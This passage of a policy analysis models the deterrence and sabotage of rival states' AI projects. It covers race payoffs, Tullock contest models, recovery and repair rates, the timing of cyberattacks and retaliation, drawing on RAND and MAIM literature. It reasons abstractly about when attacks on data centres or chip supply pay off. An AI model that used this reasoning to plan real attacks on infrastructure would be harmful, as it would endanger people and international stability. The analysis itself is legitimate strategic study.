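Abecassis expects a targeted government to continue despite the risk of delay if it believes that superintelligence will bring either permanent security or subjugation. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND go further, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state that halts its AI programme loses about as much as it would in an attack, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

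Whether they are right depends on what a state gets in return for stopping. According to *Against racing to AGI*, supporters of the race see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do worse if both race than if neither does. In the paper's example, each side gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. A side that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters to the paper's argument, but they can also illustrate the effect of a threat.

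Suppose a state that races alone loses its project to sabotage with probability q and then gets nothing. Racing alone is worth 4 × (1 − q) points on average, which is less than the 3 points from mutual restraint if q is above 25%. If sabotage only delays the project and leaves the state with 2 points, q has to be above 50% for restraint to be worth more. A threat of delay can therefore deter, but it has to be more reliable than a threat of destruction. If the rival will race anyway, a state that stops gets 0, so it does better to continue unless its project is certain to fail. Rehman and his colleagues are therefore right about a state that would be stopping alone, but their objection is much weaker if the attacker offers to stop as well.

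Delaney thinks China would probably make that offer, since a government worried enough about superintelligence to attack American projects should also be willing to limit its own. He gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down after effective attacks. He argues that the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, and that a president could present a slowdown as a safety measure. But giving in to an attack looks weak, and American leaders might think China was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" came to little.

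That 60% is one of the three figures that Delaney multiplied to get his overall estimate of about 25%. The estimate is his probability that Chinese threats or attacks keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone and slow AI development by at least six months. It is not the chance that any particular attack succeeds. It also doesn't cover how long the restraint would last, which Delaney treats as a separate question because either country might later try to build superintelligence in secret. If all three figures were ten percentage points lower, the overall estimate would be 15%, and if all three were ten points higher, it would be 39%.

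Leaders don't always weigh such odds calmly. The MIRI essay suggests that cautious ones might give up a project that looked likely to fail, even if the prize were large enough to justify the gamble. But fear of losing could also push them into risks they would normally avoid. Abecassis finds it hard to say which effect would be stronger.

Private investors may decide before the government does whether to pay for rebuilding. A lender who loses a data centre to an attack wants to know who will pay for the next one. Most construction in the Gulf, however, continued after the strikes of 2026. If investors did withdraw after a larger attack, a company could fail within months, which would be a lasting loss for the company. The country would lose less, because the staff could join other companies and a rich government could pay for new data centres itself. A government that feared subjugation would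 have a strong reason to do so.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats are useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Even without an attack, the state would have to spend money and engineers on protecting its project, leaving less for research. It might also choose safer methods if the threats applied mainly to the riskiest ones, such as letting AI systems do all the research on their successors.

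### Repeated attacks

Repeated attacks could hold a project back even if it recovered from every one of them, as happened in the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes. Simple arithmetic shows how much more damage it would take to bring a project to a stop. If an attack comes every T months and costs d months of work, a project with R months of work left needs about:

time to finish = R / (1 − d/T) months

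Suppose a project has 12 months of work left and an attack comes every three months. If each attack sets the project back one month, it takes 18 months to finish. If each sets it back two months, it takes three years. If each sets it back three months, the project never finishes, even though no single attack does permanent damage.

An attacker would have to keep causing delays while the defender learned to prevent them. If the first attack delays the project by three months and each later attack causes half the delay of the one before, the total delay will never exceed six months. Repeated delays therefore add up to a lasting loss only if the attacks stay effective, or if the target falls behind a rival before it learns to defend itself.

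### A race with a six-month lead

Suppose forecasters expect the target to finish six months before the attacker, roughly the lead over China that Wildeford and Delaney gave the United States in 2025. Neither side's finishing date is certain. Let s be the standard deviation of the difference between the two dates, which measures how far the real gap is likely to be from the forecast. If the difference follows a bell curve and an attack delays the target by d months, the attacker's chance of finishing first is:

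P = Φ((d − 6) / s)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The table compares a race that is hard to forecast with one that is easier to forecast. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Delay to the target | Attacker's chance of being first if s is 12 months | Attacker's chance if s is 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 2% |
| 3 months | 40% | 16% |
| 6 months | 50% | 50% |
| 12 months | 69% | 98% |

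When the race is hard to forecast, each month of delay adds about three percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning. A year's delay changes the winner in only 38% of cases, because the target still wins in 31% and the attacker would have won anyway in the other 31%.

In the race that is easier to forecast, the result depends on whether the delay exceeds the lead. The first three months of delay raise the attacker's chance of winning by 14 percentage points, and the next three raise it by another 34. The target is still a strong favourite after a three-month delay but is almost certain to lose after a 12-month one, so a project that recovers completely after a year may still have lost the race for good.

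It isn't obvious which column is closer to reality. The uncertainty that matters for s is about the difference between the two projects, such as whether one makes a discovery that the other misses. Forecasts of when someone will build superintelligence differ by many years, but that doesn't by itself imply a large s, because much of the uncertainty affects both projects equally. If the task turns out to be harder than expected, both finish late and the gap between them may hardly change.

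The attacker is also unsure how much delay it will cause. If the delay averages 12 months but has a standard deviation of six months, the attacker's chance in the right-hand column falls from 98% to 81%. All these figures assume that the attack uses nothing the attacker needs for its own project.

### Leads that feed on themselves

Coming second may do the target little harm if it can soon catch up. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the first country to build very capable AI could dominate the rest, and if it couldn't, the others might eventually catch up. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country that is behind could steal the leader's model. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, writes that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can help to make smarter ones.

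*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), by an economist at RAND, models the conditions under which each side would be right. The model compares two economies, a leader and a follower, once AI can do any job that a person can. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, their hardware and, in some versions, their other capital.

Several processes widen these gaps. Better AI has more uses, and using it produces data and experience that improve it further. Wider use also brings in income to pay for hardware, which allows still wider use. Other processes close the gaps. The follower copies the leader's technology, the leader runs out of new uses for AI, and the leader's hardware advantage shrinks as others build more hardware.

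In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the leader's initial advantages have faded:

yearly change in x = b × z − a × x

yearly change in z = c × x − d × z

Here a and d are the rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves, b measures how much the leader learns from wider use, and c measures how much better AI increases its use. A small lead grows if:

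b × c > a × d

Suppose both gaps start out equal, and a and d are 0.2. If b and c are 0.1, the gaps halve about every seven years, so an early lead fades and a three-month setback would be a temporary problem. If b and c are 0.3, the gaps double about every seven years, and the same setback would become a growing problem.

The value of a is negative if better AI directly speeds up its own improvement, as in an intelligence explosion. The gap in quality then causes itself to widen further, and the lead grows whatever the values of b and c.

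A hardware shortage limits how fast the leader can expand, but it may not help the follower. If the leader earns more, it can buy scarce hardware faster, and the shortage then protects its lead. Slow investment gives the follower more time but doesn't stop a gap that is already self-reinforcing.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In each, the leader began with outside advantages that lasted 3 to 24 months. The ranges in the table cover slow and fast investment.

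| Length of the head start | Simulations in which the gap tends to close | Simulations in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly affected how often the gap closed, which depended on the strength of the feedback. If the same is true of a lead won through sabotage, the attacker needs to know how easy copying is as well as how many months it will gain, because a lead of a few months can outlast a year's lead if copying is harder.

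The percentages reflect Sytsma's choice of inputs and are not forecasts. Sytsma let the direct feedback from AI quality to further improvement range from −0.3 to 0.5, with every value equally likely. Any positive value makes the lead grow, and five eighths of the range is positive, so most of the simulations were bound to end in a widening gap whatever the other inputs were. The upper limit rests on estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress, and on Sytsma's assumption that the leader keeps a quarter of the benefit to itself. If rivals copied more of the benefit, fewer leads would last.

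A widening gap can also stay small for a long time. In the simulations where the gap grew but never reached a factor of 100, the leader's income was on average about 30% higher after 20 years. Of the 2,024 simulations where the gap did reach a factor of 100, 1,942 involved AI that sped up its own improvement, and these took about ten years on average to get there. Another 80 came from reinvesting income in hardware, and two from the loop between use and learning alone.

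Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader had become five times richer. The strongest package of policies, which included tight controls on advanced chips, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI, though there were only about 80 such simulations. With self-improving AI, the package succeeded in 12% of cases. Acting much earlier raised that to about 25%, and timing often mattered more than the strength of the policies.

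These policies are lasting, whereas a single attack would shrink the gap once and leave the rates a, b, c and d unchanged. After an attack that halved it, the gap would return to its former size in seven years if it doubles every seven years, or in one year if it doubles every year. In an economy where being ahead helps the leader pull further ahead, a trailing attacker gets a lasting benefit from a single strike only if it overtakes the target, because the target would then fall further and further behind.

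The model omits wars, alliances and AI accidents, which could change this result. It also measures income, which doesn't translate directly into military power. Accidents could be especially important. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries compete over what they gain from AI after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that reaches advanced AI later could still pull ahead if it managed those risks better. A project that finishes second because of an attack might even benefit from seeing what went wrong for the winner.

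### What a delay is good for

An attacker may want a delay even if it doesn't expect to win. Hendrycks and Khoja hope states would use the time to agree on limits and develop ways to verify compliance, such as data centre inspections and technology that reveals where chips are. They doubt governments would hurry to do this without pressure, and see the threat of sabotage as one source of it.

An attack has to delay a project long enough to serve its purpose. If an agreement takes two years to negotiate and an attack delays the project by only six months, the attacker has to strike again or start earlier. Abecassis fears that fully automated AI research could lead to superintelligence before a rival noticed and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this would take months or years according to most projections. Even then, a government that waited for automated research to begin would have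 little time to negotiate. The MIRI essay recommends acting much earlier, when a country is producing advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, because a rival can observe these steps more easily. Acting earlier would also delay some of AI's benefits.

More time could also help researchers with alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Delaney suggests valuing a slowdown by multiplying the chance of solving alignment with the extra time by the value of the future that would follow. He compares this with the danger that attacks lead to nuclear war. Suppose a delay raises the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 60% but brings a probability r of a war that destroys everything of value. If the futures with and without the delay would otherwise be equally good, the delay is worth having when:

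(1 − r) × 60% > 50%

This holds if r, the risk of war, is below about 17%. If the delay raised the chance of success to only 52%, the acceptable risk would fall to about 4%.

The benefit to alignment could well be small. *Against racing to AGI* attributes to supporters of racing the argument that alignment research depends on progress in AI itself. Researchers may need to study highly capable systems to learn how to control them, and those systems could also do some of the research. If so, slowing AI development slows alignment work too. A company whose data centre has been destroyed also can't use its computers for safety research, as OpenAI could during its voluntary pauses.

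### Secrecy and haste

A target that expects more attacks has good reason to hide its work. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would harden its AI projects, make their progress hard for China to judge, and threaten massive retaliation. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting mutual sabotage without clear rules. According to Barnett and Scher, a system of mutual threats is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. An attack that drives a project into hiding therefore weakens the system meant to restrain that project.

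Hiding could also make the next attack more violent. If better computer security rules out cyberattacks, a worried rival may have only physical strikes left. Delaney suggests that people who favour mutual sabotage should oppose the highest level of security for AI projects, so that rivals can still see what is happening and intervene by milder means. Weaker security would also make the models easier to steal.

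Hendrycks and Khoja share the worry about secrecy, warning that a race between hidden, heavily protected projects would cause panic and uncontrollable escalation. They also argue that if a state hardened its projects and refused to negotiate, its rivals could treat this as proof of hostile intent. That inference is risky because a state might do the same out of fear, and its rivals could then mistake defensive measures for preparations to dominate them and attack sooner.

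Even if nothing is hidden, an attack may be dangerous because it makes the target rush. *Against racing to AGI* assumes, as several earlier papers argue, that countries in a race will give up some safety for speed. In the earlier example of a race with a six-month lead and a standard deviation of three months, a three-month delay lowers the target's chance of winning from 98% to 84%. If the target had planned three months of safety testing before finishing, it could restore the 98% by skipping the tests. The attacker would then have gained nothing in the race, and both countries would face a less carefully tested system. This risk depends largely on whether the target believes it is still racing. After an agreed slowdown, it has no reason to skip the tests.

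Other researchers at RAND would rather make attacks less worthwhile. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry more resilient to disruption, partly to deter conflict. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Resilience would shorten the delay from any attack and so weaken the reason to attack. It also conflicts with MAIM, which relies on projects remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. A rival might have trouble telling whether a data centre was built to survive an attack or to win a race.

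## How surviving knowledge changes the value of sabotage in contest models

A government that sabotages a rival's AI project uses money, engineers and knowledge of the rival's weak points, all of which it could have used elsewhere. The race examples in the previous section left this out. Economists include it in contest models, in which rivals compete for a prize by spending resources they can't recover. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) reviews research on contestants who can either improve their own performance or damage someone else's. Under the rule it gives, more sabotage is worthwhile as long as the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the difference in value between winning and losing, exceeds the value of the extra resources used.

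To apply the rule, an attacker has to know how much an attack reduces the rival's strength and for how long. In the simplest models, whatever an attack destroys stays destroyed until the contest ends. An AI project that loses its cluster but keeps its researchers, data and methods doesn't fit that assumption well.

### How the standard models treat an attack

A contest success function is a formula that turns the rivals' strengths into their probabilities of winning. Economists most often use one proposed by Gordon Tullock. If the attacker has strength X and the target has strength Y, the attacker wins with probability:

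p = X / (X + Y)

Two rivals with 100 units of strength each have equal chances of winning. If the attacker doubles its strength to 200, its chance rises from 50% to 67%. Doubling again to 400 raises it only to 80%, because each extra unit adds less than the one before.

Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, studied lobbyists who can spend on their own lobbying and on making a particular rival perform worse. Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, explains that an attack in this model directly makes the rival's effort less effective. The contest ends once the lobbyists choose how much to spend on each, so the victim has no time to repair the damage. This assumption is more reasonable for a lobbyist whose opponent discredits her the day before a vote than for an AI company with a year of work ahead.

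Konrad found that sabotage is mainly a problem when there are few contestants. The attacker pays the whole cost of weakening a rival, but all the other contestants benefit too. In an invented example, each contestant starts with 100 units and the attacker can either add 20 units to its own strength or remove 20 from one rival:

| Number of contestants | Gain from adding 20 units | Gain from removing 20 units |
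|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.5 percentage points | 5.6 percentage points |
| Three | 4.2 percentage points | 2.4 percentage points |

A third contestant cuts the value of the attack by more than half but hardly changes the value of the attacker's own progress. If the United States and China each pooled its resources into a single national project, the contest would resemble the top row. As long as several American and Chinese companies compete separately, an attack on one also helps the others.

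Kanniainen (2018), in *Cyber Technology and the Arms Race*, applied the Tullock formula to war. Two countries buy conventional weapons and develop cyber weapons. A country whose cyber programme succeeds can then attack its enemy's weapons before the fighting starts. If it has spent an amount a on cyber weapons of effectiveness λ, it destroys a fraction λa of the enemy's arsenal, and its chance of winning becomes:

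p = X / (X + Y × (1 − λa))

In Kanniainen's model, both countries finish their spending before the cyberattack, so the victim can't rebuild. If the countries are equally armed, destroying half of the enemy's weapons raises the attacker's chance of winning from 50% to 67%, and destroying the other half raises it to 100%. Cyber spending therefore has increasing returns, unlike spending on conventional weapons. In the extreme case, the attacker needs only a tiny army to win, which Kanniainen describes as a world with a ruling superpower.

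That extreme case requires an attack that can reach everything the enemy needs to compete. Weapons are physical objects, so an attacker could in principle disable them all, but much of an AI project's strength is its staff's knowledge and files they can copy to another site.

### Separating the exposed part from the rest

The Tullock formula can allow for what survives if the target's strength has two parts. The extension that follows is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from Konrad or Kanniainen. Let:

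Y = K + F × exp(−σs)

K is the strength that survives any attack, and F is the exposed strength. The attacker spends s on sabotage, and σ measures how effective that spending is. Each unit of spending removes the same proportion of the remaining F, so each unit destroys less than the one before.

The attacker can compare one more unit of spending on its own project with a first unit spent on sabotage. If a unit of spending adds one unit to X, the two choices raise its chance of winning by about:

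gain from own effort = Y / (X + Y)²

gain from sabotage = σ × X × F / (X + Y)²

Dividing the gain from sabotage by the gain from own effort shows that sabotage is the better choice when:

σ × X × F / Y > 1

F/Y is the exposed share, the fraction of the target's strength that an attack can remove. Suppose both sides have a strength of 100 and σ is 0.02. The table shows the ratio of the two gains, and the attacker's chance of winning if it spends 50 units or an unlimited amount on sabotage.

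| Exposed share | Gain from sabotage divided by gain from own effort | Chance of winning after 50 units of sabotage | Chance after unlimited sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 73% | 100% |
| 50% | 1 | 59% | 67% |
| 20% | 0.4 | 53% | 56% |

If the attacker spent the 50 units on its own project instead, its chance of winning would be 60%. Sabotage is clearly better than that if everything the target has is exposed, and clearly worse if only a fifth is. With only a fifth exposed, even unlimited spending on sabotage can't raise the attacker's chance above 56%, because sabotage can't destroy the other 80 of the target's 100 units.

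Surviving knowledge also limits how much an attacker should spend on sabotage. If all of the rival's project is exposed to sabotage, a unit of sabotage is always worth twice as much as a unit of the attacker's own effort, no matter how much the attacker has already spent, so the attacker should put its whole budget into sabotage. If four fifths of the project is exposed, sabotage starts out 1.6 times as valuable. After about 69 units of spending, the exposed part has shrunk from 80 to 20, and the attacker should go back to improving its own project.

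The earlier evidence helps indicate which row applies. Stopping a training run puts only a small share of a project's strength at risk if sound checkpoints exist elsewhere. Destroying most of the project's chips puts much more at risk, especially if models do a large part of the research.

### What changes the comparison

Under the Tullock formula, the side that is behind has less reason to choose sabotage. If the attacker's strength is 50 and the target's is 100, every value in the table's second column halves. Even if everything were exposed, the attacker would be indifferent between sabotage and own effort, because a weak contestant gains a lot from each unit it adds to its own strength. This conflicts with the usual picture of MAIM, in which the trailing state threatens sabotage.

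However, the result depends on the choice of formula. Amegashie also presents a model in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the contestants' outputs. In that model, removing a unit from the rival's output is worth exactly as much as adding a unit to one's own, and the condition becomes σ × F > 1. The exposed share matters as much as before, but it no longer matters whether the attacker is ahead or behind. With an exposed strength of 100 and σ at 0.02, sabotage would again be twice as valuable to the trailing attacker as its own effort.

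A trailing state's own progress may also be unusually expensive. If chip export controls force it to spend two units to gain one unit of strength, sabotage needs to be only half as effective to match that investment. Between equally strong rivals with σ at 0.02, the exposed share would then have to be above 25% instead of 50%. Export controls could therefore make sabotage more attractive to the country they restrict.

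A more serious objection is that K and F may not add up, because knowledge is worth less without chips. In the earlier model of research pace, which multiplied labour by compute, a team that lost nine tenths of its chips kept only 32% of its pace. If a project's strength fell in the same way, it would drop from 100 to 32. If knowledge and chips instead added 50 units each, it would drop only to 55. An attacker with a strength of 100 would have a 76% chance of winning in the first case and 65% in the second.

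Riyanto and Wang show in *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* that a two-player contest in which sabotage has a multiplicative effect is equivalent to a standard Tullock contest with a more complicated cost function. Their findings suggest that contestants may sabotage each other more when they are similarly productive. That would make a close race between AI projects more dangerous than one with a clear leader.

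The additive formula is therefore most convincing when the project can soon get other chips, because its surviving knowledge lets it use them well from the day they are installed. If the contest ends before replacements arrive, a team with excellent knowledge and no computers may have very little usable strength.

### The timing of an attack

Repair reduces the damage in the time between the attack and the moment when the rivals' strengths decide the outcome. If the damage halves every three months, the fraction left after t months is:

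remaining damage = (1/2)^(t/3)

An attack on future chip supply has the opposite effect. In the earlier example of a country whose compute doubles each year, the shortage keeps growing if all deliveries stop. The table compares the two kinds of damage, again with illustrative numbers.

| Time between attack and decision | Damage left if it halves every three months | Share of planned chips missing if deliveries stop |
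|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 79% | 8% |
| 3 months | 50% | 20% |
| 6 months | 25% | 33% |
| 12 months | 6% | 50% |
| 24 months | Less than 1% | 75% |

A model with no repair stage is a fair approximation when the attack comes a few weeks before the decision, but it greatly exaggerates the effect of an attack a year before. If everything is exposed and σ is 0.02, sabotage is twice as valuable as own effort on the day of the decision, equally valuable three months before it, and only an eighth as valuable a year before it. The attacker's own effort would also lose some value over a year as its methods became dated, so the true gap at one year is smaller.

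An attacker who wants to interrupt a rival's current work should therefore wait, while one who wants to cut off its supply of chips should act early. A late attack is hard to time if nobody knows when the decisive moment will come. An AI project may have no fixed date, as an election does, and outsiders may not learn that a model has reached a critical capability until its developer is already using it.

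The advice to wait also assumes that strength on a particular date decides the contest. That might be true of a military confrontation, where the outcome depends on which systems each side can use that day. In a race to finish a piece of work, the project doesn't get back the time it worked at reduced strength. If the remaining damage halves every three months, the total shortfall is 3/ln(2), or about 4.3, months of the damaged part's normal work. If that part was a fifth of the project's strength, the project loses about 26 days of its normal output.

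Those 26 days stay lost whether the attack comes one year or three years before the finish, unless the project later makes up for them by working faster. An early attack can therefore delay a rival's finish by nearly a month while having almost no effect on its strength at the decisive moment.

### Races in which knowledge accumulates

Economists have also modelled research races directly, without treating strength as a single number. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, considers two firms that each try to make a discovery before the other. Let u be a firm's current research effort and z its stock of knowledge from past research. In slightly simplified notation:

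yearly change in z = u − δ × z

rate of discovery = α × u + γ × z^ψ

The firm's stock of knowledge grows with new research and shrinks at the rate δ as the firm forgets. The rate of discovery is the chance per unit of time that the firm succeeds, given that nobody has succeeded yet. α and γ set how much current and past research, respectively, contribute to this rate. If ψ is 1, each unit of knowledge helps equally, and if ψ is above 1, knowledge has increasing returns.

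Many earlier models set γ to zero, which leaves out any advantage from surviving knowledge. In those models, a firm that has worked for five years has no better chance of success tomorrow than a newcomer with the same research budget, so losing all its past results wouldn't set it back. In Doraszelski's model, an attack that stopped a firm's research would reduce its research effort, u, to zero, but its existing knowledge, z, would only decay at the rate δ. With δ at 0.2 a year, as in his main examples, the firm would lose about 5% of its knowledge during a three-month stoppage.

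Doraszelski finds that a firm with a large stock of knowledge can spend less, since its past work may still produce the discovery. When ψ is 1, the firm that is behind always spends more than the leader and gradually closes the gap. In one example, the leader starts with 1.5 times the knowledge that both firms would eventually settle at, and the follower starts with none. The follower wins 14% of races that end almost immediately, but 28% of all races.

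A project that lost all its knowledge but kept its budget would be in roughly the follower's position, at a serious disadvantage but with a real chance of winning. A project that lost only a few months of research and kept what it knew would be much closer to even.

The opposite result is also possible. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, find that the leader in a two-stage patent race does more research than the follower. If this model fits better, an attack that puts a project behind could also lead its owners to spend less on it, turning a short delay into a long one. But they also find that both firms try harder if the follower catches up, so an attacker that drew level with the leader might face a more determined opponent.

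Doraszelski cites studies of high-end computers and disk drives in which trailing firms tried harder to innovate. He also notes that after the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project sped up its work and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. These cases favour his account, though firms that gave up early are less likely to appear in such histories.

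AI research may have increasing returns, because better models help to build their successors. Doraszelski solved his model for 1,458 combinations of inputs, half of them with increasing returns. In that half, the follower consistently outspent the leader in only 13% of cases, although the gap in knowledge consistently narrowed in 68%. A trailing firm often held back until it had enough knowledge to make the effort worthwhile. An attacked project that keeps its knowledge may already have enough to justify that effort.

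Doraszelski's formula allows past research to produce a discovery even if all current work has stopped. This probably overstates an interrupted AI project's chances, since a project with no chips is unlikely to complete a model from past research alone. Doraszelski acknowledges that if past research were useful only in combination with current work, the leader would have more reason to keep spending and the follower would find it harder to catch up.

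### What a month of delay costs

Critics of MAIM are right that sabotage usually only delays a project, but a project's own spending also changes only the timing. If two rivals will both reach a capability eventually, an extra billion dollars brings one side's date forward, and sabotage pushes the other side's date back. In a two-sided race where only the gap between those dates matters, a month gained either way has the same value, so the attacker should compare the cost of gaining a month by each method.

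Suppose, with invented figures, that a state can finish one month sooner by spending another $1 billion on its own project. It could instead spend $50 million on an operation with a 25% chance of delaying its rival by two weeks, or half a month. Let q be the chance of success, d the delay if the operation succeeds, and r the average time that retaliation would cost the attacker. The average gain is:

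gain = q × d − r

Without retaliation, the operation gains 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 months on average, or about four days. The same $50 million would gain only 0.05 months if the state spent it on its own project. Sabotage therefore gains 2.5 months per $1 billion, even though three out of four operations fail and the successful ones cause only a two-week delay.

The advantage disappears quickly if the rival hits back.

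| Average cost of retaliation | Net gain from the operation | Net gain per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 months | 2.5 months |
| 0.05 months | 0.075 months | 1.5 months |
| 0.1 months | 0.025 months | 0.5 months |
| 0.2 months | A loss of 0.075 months | A loss of 1.5 months |

If retaliation sets the attacking state back by more than 0.075 months on average (a little over two days), the state would do better to spend the $50 million on its own project. If the average setback is 0.2 months (six days), the state loses about two days overall, in addition to the $50 million.

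The rate of 2.5 months per $1 billion probably won't hold for a full $1 billion of sabotage, because operations after the easiest one will usually cost more. Suppose each operation costs twice as much as the one before and has the same average effect, 0.125 months. The first costs $50 million and the second $100 million, both less than the $125 million the attacker would need to gain 0.125 months through its own work. The third costs $200 million and isn't worth it. The attacker would spend $150 million on sabotage, gain a quarter of a month, and put the rest of its budget into its own project.

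A month of the attacker's own progress may also be worth more than a month of the rival's delay, because progress improves the attacker's position against every competitor and produces knowledge that is useful for later models. But a state that wants time for negotiations or safety research gains nothing from speeding up its own project. Its alternative to sabotage is diplomacy, so the price comparison above doesn't apply.

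The size of the prize affects how much contestants spend and can also affect how they divide that spending between productive effort and sabotage. Amegashie describes a two-stage contest in which a larger prize increases productive effort up to a certain value, above which all further spending goes to sabotage. People in laboratory experiments also sabotage each other more when the difference between winning and losing is larger. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that, in their model, a smaller advantage for the winner makes it easier for states to sustain a mutual pause in developing superintelligence. Assuring the losing side of an acceptable future might therefore reduce both racing and sabotage.

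### Retaliation

Kanniainen's model includes a cyber counterattack. A country knows whether its own cyber programme has succeeded but not whether its enemy's has. If two countries start equally armed and the enemy's programme has failed, an attack that destroys half of the enemy's weapons gives the attacker a 67% chance of winning. If the enemy's programme has succeeded, the enemy can destroy half of the attacker's weapons in return, which brings the attacker's chance back to 50%.

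A country is more willing to attack when cyber programmes rarely succeed, since its enemy probably can't respond in kind. This makes secret defences and secret means of retaliation poor deterrents. A rival might hold back if it knew the target could retaliate, but it will ignore a capability it thinks the target lacks.

The two sides may also differ in how much of their strength is exposed to attack. Suppose both have a strength of 100, and in an exchange of attacks each loses everything that is exposed. If the exposed share is one fifth for both, each side's chance of winning stays at 50%, and both have wasted resources. If it is two fifths for the attacker and one fifth for the target, the attacker's chance falls to 43%. A project that relies heavily on a few large clusters and automated researchers should therefore be reluctant to start such an exchange, even if its own attack would succeed.

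A government could retaliate outside AI, through trade restrictions, arrests or military force, and that harm is hard to express as months of AI progress. Chowdhury and Gürtler include punishment and the effort of hiding an attack among the costs of sabotage. Secrecy can reduce the risk of punishment, but it rules out some of the most damaging methods. It also makes the attack less useful as a warning, because a target that doesn't know it has been attacked has no reason to change its behaviour.

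### Attacks that work only once

A cyberattack often exposes the weakness it used, so an attacker deciding whether to strike today should take into account losing the chance to use that weakness later. Kanniainen points out that the victim may also learn by taking apart the attacker's software.

Whether an attacker should wait depends on how long the weakness lasts compared with the damage. Suppose strength on a date 12 months from now will decide the contest, and damage halves every three months. Only 6% of the damage from an attack today would remain by then. If the target has a 10% chance each month of finding and repairing the weakness, there is a 28% chance that it will still exist after a year, when an attack would have its full effect. Waiting is therefore worth about 4.5 times as much as attacking today. If the monthly chance of repair is 30%, the chance that the weakness survives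 the year falls to about 1%, and attacking today is better.

In a race to a finish line, the attacker has little reason to wait, because an early attack wastes as much of the target's working time as a later one. The attacker would then want to use each weakness before someone repairs it. Quick repairs make attacks less likely to succeed, but they could also encourage the attacker to act sooner.

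### How the defender changes the calculation

The target can lower σ, the effectiveness of sabotage, by learning from each attack. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker and a defender who both use AI and compete across many possible points of attack. If what the defender learns at one point applies fully to all the others, the attacker gains no advantage from having more points to attack. If the lessons don't carry over at all, the defence of each point becomes ineffective as the number of points grows.

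In the earlier illustration, a defender who cut σ from 0.02 to 0.01 would halve the value of sabotage relative to effort on the attacker's own project. If half the target's strength was exposed, this ratio would fall from 1 to 0.5, and further attacks would be a poor use of money.

Bono argues that defenders tend to spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on sharing what they learn. Better private protection can send the attacker to someone else, while shared information helps everyone, including companies that paid nothing for it. AI companies in the same country have a similar problem. Each would benefit from knowing how an attack on a competitor worked, but may not want to reveal its own weaknesses to rivals.

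Chowdhury and Gürtler say the cost of defence is relatively unexplored in research on contests. In an invented example, both sides have a strength of 100 units, half of the target's strength is exposed, and the attacker has 50 units to spend. The target can spend 10 units on protection, which reduces its strength to 90 but lowers the exposed share to a fifth.

| Target's choice | Attacker's chance without an attack | Attacker's chance after 50 units of sabotage |
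|---|---|---|
| No protection | 50% | 59% |
| Protection | 53% | 56% |

Protection helps the target if it is attacked but leaves it worse off otherwise. With these numbers, protection is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above about 44%. As Hendrycks and Khoja argue, a threat can therefore help the attacker even if no attack follows. Here, an attacker that didn't carry out its threat could still put its 50 units into its own project, which would raise its chance of winning to 62.5%.

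Chowdhury and Gürtler report that people who expect sabotage often make less effort. In three-player experiments, those who were ahead before the last round attracted the most sabotage, and the prospect of this discouraged players from working hard early on. In Kanniainen's model, if two countries are equally good at cyberattacks and war is cheap, they buy as many weapons as they would have without cyber technology. If only one country can launch cyberattacks, both buy fewer weapons. An AI developer that expects sabotage might make less effort, carry on as before, or spend more to make up for expected losses, so an attacker can't assume that a threat will slow its rival down.

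### The numbers that are missing

Researchers have little data to test these models. Chowdhury and Gürtler found in 2015 that field studies of sabotage hardly existed outside sport, because people seldom record sabotage. Sport is unusually easy to study because officials watch every contest and record fouls. Amegashie reports 2,564 alleged cases of interference in British horse racing in 2010, of which 847 led to a guilty verdict. These records help show when people cheat, but they are little help in estimating how much an attack would weaken a research project.

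AI developers' records of failures help to estimate the recovery rate after small interruptions. Companies could also estimate their own exposed share by working out what they would still have if a particular site disappeared, though they have good reasons not to publish the answer. The effectiveness of sabotage is harder to estimate, because governments keep their operations secret and a failed attack may never become known. Kanniainen mentions apparently unsuccessful attempts to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme, which have drawn much less attention than Stuxnet. An estimate based only on famous cases would probably be too high.

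The uncertainties in the inputs multiply, so the result is much more uncertain than any single input. Suppose an operation costs $20 million to $200 million, has a 5% to 50% chance of success, and causes a delay of three days to two months if it succeeds. The average delay per $1 billion spent then ranges from about 0.025 months, or less than a day, to 50 months. The highest figure is 2,000 times the lowest, before counting retaliation.

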